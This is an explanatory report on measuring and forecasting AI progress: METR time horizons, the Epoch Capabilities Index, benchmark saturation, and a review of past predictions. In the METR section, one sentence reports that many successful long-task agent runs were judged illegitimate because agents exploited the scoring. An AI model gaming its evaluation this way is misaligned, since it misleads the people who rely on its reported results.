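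Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so it is hard to tell which change caused the speedup. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on this setting, so the result would make sense if the new training mostly improved the kinds of work that developers trained for.

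Reasoning models also made better agents, which can run code, read the result and decide what to do next. Long tasks require high reliability. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Small gains in accuracy, or in noticing errors, can therefore make much longer tasks feasible. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 could complete programming tasks about 4 minutes long, and that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could complete tasks about 12 hours long, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents manage far shorter tasks in the messier work inside AI companies.

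### Pretraining speeds up again

Pretraining began to improve quickly in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the research organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it.

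If the acceleration is real, it may be a burst of catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once with plenty of spare computing power. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

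METR reached a different view of Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different companies and measures. But a speed-up from stored-up research would end when that research ran out, while better AI could keep speeding up the work.

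New models now arrive every few weeks. In ten days of November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google completed its Gemini 4 range and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 reasons before every answer, and developers cannot turn this off. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models released in the year by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many were small or specialised versions, so the count is a poor guide to progress. The next large step may take longer. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

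### New sources of progress, or a run of one-offs

Since 2023, the main source of progress has shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and progress in pretraining has since picked up too. This gives optimists reasonable grounds to expect that another method will be available when gains from the current ones slow. The methods that took over had also existed for years. Neural networks had been used to read cheques since 1996, and a system trained with reinforcement learning had beaten a Go champion eight years before o1. Researchers mostly had to find out that a known method now worked, usually because they had more data or faster computers. Some method that looks marginal today may turn out the same way.

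On the other hand, many of the gains could happen only once, such as those from starting to use the text of the whole web. Reinforcement learning grew very fast because it began at a tiny fraction of the scale of pretraining, and it can't keep growing that fast once it has caught up. A contributor to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on LessWrong, estimates that if this effect ends soon, it will have brought the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

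These views are compatible, because a series of one-off gains looks like a steady trend as long as each arrives before the last runs out. Hindsight is a harder problem, since anyone who lists the gains already knows which methods succeeded. A forecaster in the 1990s might have picked genetic algorithms, which recombine the best of many trial solutions, or artificial life, which let programs copy themselves and mutate. Neither produced anything like ChatGPT. The methods that succeeded also all needed much more computing power than earlier ones, so if computing power stopped growing, several possible sources of progress could end together.

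The time it takes for a replacement method to work has also varied widely. Reasoning models arrived less than two years after GPT-4, and another change that quick would barely affect a forecast for 2040. But 26 years passed between the *Nature* paper on backpropagation and AlexNet, and a wait that long starting now would last until 2052.

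## Measured rates of progress

To tell how fast AI has improved, a forecaster needs one quantity measured the same way year after year, ideally from 1956 until now. The dates when new methods arrived do not show how fast AI was improving between them. Most tests of AI last only a few years, but a handful of series of measurements run for decades.

### Chess, speech and computing power

Chess has one of the longest records, because programs have had tournament ratings since the 1960s. The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half:

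expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 50 points higher than the opponent should score about 57%, and one rated 500 points higher should score about 95%. The best chess programs gained roughly 50 points a year for four decades, so each year's best was a slight favourite against the previous year's and would have easily beaten one from ten years earlier. Progress did not obviously slow during either AI winter. MIT's program Mac Hack played at around 1,500 in 1967. At 50 points a year, programs would have reached Garry Kasparov's level of about 2,800 in 1993, four years before Deep Blue beat him.

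Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. IBM reports that its systems had an error rate of 43% on recorded telephone conversations in 1995, 15.2% in 2004 and 6.9% in 2016. The rate fell by about 11% a year up to 2004 and about 6% a year afterwards, even though deep learning arrived in the later period. The comparison is a little unfair to deep learning, because people make errors too (about 4%, by IBM's estimate) and the last few mistakes are probably the hardest to remove.

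In image recognition, by contrast, the best error rate in the ImageNet competition fell only from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, before AlexNet cut it to 15.3% in 2012. By 2017, when the competition ended, it was 2.3%. So deep learning brought a sudden jump in image recognition but no faster progress, on average, on the other task.

Training compute is the only series that covers nearly the whole period. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated it for 123 notable systems. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. After that it doubled roughly every six months, largely because developers began to spend far more on each training run. Over a decade, the slower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the faster rate by about a million. Epoch AI later estimated growth of four to five times a year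 for the leading models, so the faster pace lasted well into the 2020s. Rosenblatt's perceptron took less than a million operations to train, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25.

But compute measures AI's inputs rather than its results. Each tenfold increase in compute has lowered a language model's loss by only about 11%. The series also leaves out whole branches of the field. XCON, the expert system that DEC used to configure computers, ran on hand-written rules, so it used no training compute.

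### Better algorithms in the slow years

Faster computers explain only part of the improvement. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined the part that came from better algorithms, which improve performance on the same hardware. The domains were chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, two kinds of logical and mathematical problem-solving software, and some forms of machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. Most of the algorithmic improvements were small, and over a period of years they formed a fairly smooth curve.

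This is good evidence that technical work continued when funders lost interest, at least in these domains. It is weaker evidence about algorithms in general, because some of the domains may have attracted attention because they had improved. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes this point about mixed integer programming, a technique used for problems such as timetabling. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, avoided this problem by collecting algorithms from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. About half the algorithm families they studied had improved little or not at all, although a minority had improved faster than hardware.

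Machine learning had made the least impressive progress of the domains Grace reviewed in 2013, just after AlexNet. Gains in percentage accuracy had diminished steeply over the preceding decades, although progress was faster on some vision tasks. Anyone who extended these trends would have expected steady progress in chess and factoring but rather little in machine learning, which later produced ChatGPT.

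### Why most tests wear out

Grace's curves could run for decades because chess ratings and the size of a factored number have no maximum. Benchmark scores do have a maximum, so a benchmark can no longer show improvement once systems approach full marks. Researchers then call it saturated and write a harder one, whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that a good trend line for speech recognition in 2013 would not have helped anyone predict that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016. By 2018, language models had passed the human score on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks.

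AI systems now saturate benchmarks quickly. Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI had declared the set saturated. The benchmark had lasted fourteen months, while the ImageNet competition ran for seven years.

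A benchmark's shorter life does not have to mean faster progress. If its problems are about equally hard, a steadily improving system that can solve one can soon solve nearly all of them, so the score rises quickly. Developers may also work hardest on the most closely watched tests. Still, mathematicians wrote these problems to remain too hard for AI for years, and the test's design probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

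### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works much like Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Every model gets an ability C, every benchmark gets a difficulty D, and a number a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an old model scored 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and a newer model has taken only the hard test and scored 60%. The old model's scores show how much harder the second test is, so the newer model can go on the same scale without taking the easy one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

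Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only slightly above Epoch AI's rate. On Anthropic's own version, however, scores have risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Mowshowitz reports that METR puts the ratio at 1.9, and that its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

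The size of Anthropic's speed-up depends on which models are included. The estimate was about 1.7 times before METR added models that Anthropic had not released. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart several ways and found that the data also fit quite well with a single jump when the much larger Claude Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast.

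### METR's time horizons

An index point has no meaning outside the index. METR wanted a unit that people could recognise, so it chose human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time.

METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were 66 snippets of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest gave human experts up to eight hours to make progress on a research problem. METR timed people on the tasks, ran each model on them many times, and fitted a curve for the chance of success:

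p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log2(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. If h is 16 hours and b is 0.6, the model completes about 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 3.2-hour tasks, and 23% of 64-hour tasks.

Those numbers roughly match Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026. Every's *The fallacy of the 16 hour agent* gives its horizon as over 16 hours at 50% success but a little over three hours at 80%. It also explains that the 16 hours are how long the tasks would take a person, and that an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, but it would be about five minutes if the curve above held that far out.

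The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is not obviously closing. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 80% horizon is a quarter to a tenth as long as the 50% one, and that both have followed very similar trends. If task lengths double every four months, a model reaches a given length at 80% success eight to thirteen months after one reaches it at 50%. Employers who need 80% success would therefore have to wait about a year longer than the 50% chart, which most people quote, suggests.

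METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its later estimates are faster, but they depend heavily on the tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a new set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The trend became steeper because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, even though the models themselves had not changed. A doubling time of 89 days means growth of about 17-fold per year (2^4.1).

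| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, tasks of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Usual later reading | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| After the update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR says the new overall doubling time lies within the confidence interval of the old one, unlike these figures for the period since 2024 alone. But that interval assumes an entirely new set of tasks, while the two sets overlap substantially, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty. Growth of 10-fold a year and growth of 17-fold a year would lead to very different forecasts if extended for long.

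By early 2026 this test was also becoming too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the enlarged task set "nearly saturated". METR can place a model accurately only if it fails enough of the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few that the top of its estimated range was 13 times the bottom, a gap of about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy these estimates are, and METR later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers at METR also judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, usually because the agent had exploited the scoring.

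METR published its replacement set of tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The trend seems to have continued past the old limit. But METR partly estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, so the newest points on the chart are probably less reliable than the older ones.

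The human times have other weaknesses, which bias the horizons in opposite directions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review on the blog emptysqua.re, points out that METR gave people eight hours and counted only those who finished. The people who gave up would have needed longer, so the recorded times for hard tasks are too short and the horizons are too low. But METR's testers were often skilled programmers new to the particular problem. An employee who already knows the code may need only a tenth of the time, which would make the horizons too high for judging whether AI can do that employee's job.

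Another difficulty is that the tasks don't represent ordinary paid work well. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and are much "cleaner" than that work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people, rather than automatic tests, judged the work as a whole.

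### Benchmark tasks and real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks this difference is large enough to make the chart seriously misleading. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares benchmark horizons with records of how agents perform for staff at OpenAI and Google. In those records, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The horizons he derives from benchmarks are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

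Naam's benchmark figure is an estimate. METR had no horizons for the newest models when he wrote, so he started from their scores on the Epoch index and applied the rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. This gives nearly nine hours, compared with 16 minutes in OpenAI's records. The last 80% horizon METR had measured, a little over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is only about 12 times OpenAI's figure. Naam says METR expected a gap of up to tenfold because its testers were slower than specialists. So a good part of the discrepancy may come from how METR timed people, and that part would exist even if agents did equally well in both settings.

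An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With b at 0.6, that cuts the measured horizon to a fifth of what it would be if every request were possible. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but an error of a few percentage points in it would greatly change his 16-minute estimate.

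Even a 33-fold gap would hardly affect a forecast for 2040 if it stayed the same size, because it is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the benchmark's pace. Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, but his more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on the benchmark trend. If that continues, progress on real work could fall further behind the benchmark every year.

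OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents in October thus succeeded more often on the longer tasks than agents in March had on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. An employer would care about those failures, since somebody has to find them, but they are not evidence that progress in general has slowed.

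Little data supports either reading. Google has published only one period, so the case about growth depends entirely on OpenAI, and four months is long enough for just one doubling at the benchmark's pace. The mix of tasks was also changing, and OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures understate progress if staff handed over harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if staff learned which jobs agents do well.

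The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 72% when answering technical questions, 29% when building environments for training and testing, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. These results are somewhat at odds with OpenAI's claim, in an earlier post in September, that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition allowed for human direction, which presumably explains much of the discrepancy.

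METR's update came out on the same day as Naam's essay and partly supports it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to reply to a critic who had cited METR and the Epoch index as signs of very rapid progress.

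Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much unsupervised work an employer can give AI today. He has a weaker case that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind its benchmark results. That trend would matter more for 2040, and another year of OpenAI's figures should help to test whether it exists.

### What "faster than before" can mean

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say how fast AI is improving, because no measure of capability has equal units. A rise from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 21, but a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. He thinks benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better.

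Whether progress looks exponential or steady depends partly on the unit. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, grows by more hours each time. By Naam's rule of thumb, each doubling adds five points to the Epoch index, so the same progress appears there as a straight line.

Lewis's argument doesn't apply to abrupt speedups in progress. The ratio between the rate just after the change and the rate just before it is the same on any smooth scale, because stretching the scale at that point stretches both rates equally. So it is meaningful to say that progress in image recognition sped up in 2012, or that progress in language models did in 2024, provided that the same tests cover both sides of the date. This doesn't help compare dates that are far apart, such as 1985 and 2025, since no general test of AI covers both.

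Measuring tasks by human working time does not solve the problem, even though an hour was as long in 1956 as it is now, because the time horizon depends on the kind of task. Computers of the 1950s could already add a million numbers, which would take a person about 35 working weeks at five seconds each. Their time horizon was therefore longer than a working week for arithmetic, but zero for writing a program from a description. The range of tasks that machines can do has grown enormously since then, and METR's chart largely leaves this out because nearly all its tasks involve software. Advanced AI would have to do most of the work people do at a computer, so when it arrives depends on that range at least as much as on the length of the longest programming task.

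## How past predictions about AI turned out

Researchers have been predicting when AI would reach various milestones since the 1950s, so we can check some of their forecasts. The most famous ones were decades too early, and people often cite them as a reason to distrust any forecast for 2040. But many forecasts from the last few years underestimated AI progress.

### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, that made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

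All four predictions were due by 1967. The chess prediction came true thirty years late. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, though mathematicians could dispute its importance. The music prediction is hard to score because Simon and Newell didn't say how many critics had to agree. The psychology prediction failed. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon nevertheless called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a point about what computers could eventually do, but he was wrong about the timing.

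Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960, which makes its deadline 1980. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the claim, because Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage depends on which jobs machines do relatively best, so people can keep some jobs even if machines are able to do them all. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about what machines could do.

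The most extreme forecast of the period may be a journalist's invention. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. But Muehlhauser found that Minsky had written in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline for that forecast passed in the 1990s.

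Simon and Minsky were unusually optimistic even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs heard Minsky's bets about future computers and asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question in the 1960s, he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours but would probably have sided with the doubters after more than 40.

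Researchers' promises differed from one AI boom to the next. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about useful expert systems for narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three predictions of human-level AI that individuals published from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power, not the success of expert systems.

### The claim that AI is always twenty years away

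A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked this against 95 predictions going back to the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to one date, using the midpoint of any range. In 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones, that date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups' predictions looked just like the 15 that had already failed.

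Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the column used to separate the groups recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again and found that 27% of AI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for people working specifically on AGI and 47% for futurists. The tendency to predict AI about twenty years ahead therefore seems to be strongest among enthusiasts, although the groups are small.

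The data had other problems. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, 65 predictions remained after the project removed duplicates, survey averages and statements that weren't about general AI. Muehlhauser found that 46 of those came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews. People who make public predictions may also be unusually optimistic. AI Impacts found that about half of the surveys it checked gave later dates than public statements by similar people, typically by around a decade.

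Current predictions' resemblance to failed ones is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because forecasts of early dates can be proved wrong sooner. If half of all forecasters in 2000 had predicted human-level AI in 20 years and the other half in 60, only the first half could have been proved wrong by 2026, however bad the second half's reasoning was. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this objection, and notes that it isn't necessarily irrational to keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always see about a 50% chance of it arriving within 20 years, since 0.966^20 is about 0.5. But such a forecaster would have to believe that decades of research had brought AI no closer.

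The dates given in most of the later predictions haven't arrived yet. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date by which AI would be more likely than not is 2042. The failures that people remember are mostly from a few early forecasts. All six forecasts from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts calculates that if they were like the rest, there would be only a 1.6% chance of this happening.

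### Driverless cars and radiologists

Some of the best-known failed predictions since 2010 were about deployment. In 2016 Lyft co-founder John Zimmer wrote that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would nearly end in major American cities by 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

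Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. A car that could drive itself in one sunny, carefully mapped area had arrived within Zimmer's five years. But Waymo still had to test and map each new city, buy vehicles and get permission to run them. In February 2026 it reported over 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, a tiny share of the country's car journeys. The delay was also partly technical, because a car that can drive anywhere a person can is harder to build than a taxi that works in Phoenix.

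Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. The ten-year deadline falls at the end of 2026. Software now helps to read many kinds of scan, but radiologists are still responsible for most diagnoses, and they also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. According to the same article, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

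### Forecasts that expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and debating their forecasts in teams. Some of the forecasts were about AI in the near future and can now be checked.

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%,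 and experts 24.6%. Four errors in the same direction look like a mistake rather than bad luck, but it may have been a single mistake, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four questions.

On the 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individually, they did not beat a formula that extended the current trend.

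In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts made since early 2025, including his own, and found a similar error. Superforecasters and the public expected the least progress, and AI experts somewhat more. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, but things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to what he had expected for 2030.

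Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which rising from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as rising from 10% to 20%. If a forecaster sees a gain of two points and expects another two, the forecast will be far too low.

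AI's progress in research mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Full validation could take years, but Todd points out that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

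Although many past forecasts were too low, one group of unusually optimistic forecasters came close to predicting how AI would score on benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its posts on X, who forecast results on five benchmarks for the end of that year. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a set of machine learning problems. They were too low on cybersecurity and ordinary computer use, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made them far more optimistic than most experts.

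### AI 2027 scored by its own authors

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding and then research at a leading company and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the scenario with events and estimates that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three.

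The 65% depends on how the authors weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the authors averaged within each category before averaging across categories. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will have, which is a sensible reason. Todd reports a later range of 70% to 90%.

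The scenario overestimated progress on a coding benchmark and underestimated revenue. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. By its authors' count, the score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. The scenario also predicted that its largest company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

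### Benchmarks too low, deployment too early

Forecasts about self-driving cars and radiologists fit a pattern of underestimating what AI can do and overestimating how soon people will use it, but forecasts of how much people would use and pay for generative AI don't. The table gives median or typical forecasts from the 2025 survey and from the panels Todd examined.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
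|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security tasks) score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
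| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Both measures of use in the table, revenue and assisted work, were higher than expected. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because a few companies with many programmers can spend enormous sums. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that AI use falls short of expectations.

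A better dividing line may be between software and everything else. Existing subscribers can get a new model at once, but a robotaxi company has to buy cars and a hospital has to decide who is liable for a missed tumour. The 2022 tournament offers some support from outside AI, because its participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

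Forecasts of capability show the same split between tasks that need physical equipment and tasks that don't. Levermore (2023) compared a 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened and judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and coding, but slower in robotics and game playing. A table of surveyed milestones in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* shows that researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. AI was writing such programs by 2021, but nobody had built the laundry robot when the table was published. The split is rough at best, because game playing needs no equipment and still progressed more slowly than expected.

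It would favour early adoption of advanced AI, which by definition does work at a computer. But some computer work is more like radiology than chat. A tax adviser or an engineer signs off on the result, and may be slow to hand the job over even when the software is good enough.

The forecasts also differ in how far ahead they looked. Nearly all those that underestimated progress looked one to three years ahead, during a period of unusually fast progress, while Simon, Minsky and Zimmer looked five to thirty years ahead. People may expect too little of the next few years and too much of the distant future. The 2016 survey is some evidence against this, because its forecasts over similar periods included both overestimates and underestimates, but it is only one survey.

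### Memorable failures, vague words and interested graders

Any list of past predictions is a biased sample. Writers repeat Simon's forecast because it was so wrong, while few quote Claude Shannon, a founder of computer science, who said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Todd's sample may be biased the other way, since he looked back after 18 months of fast AI progress. A similar review in 2020, when a predicted million robotaxis had not arrived, would probably have found that people had expected too much.

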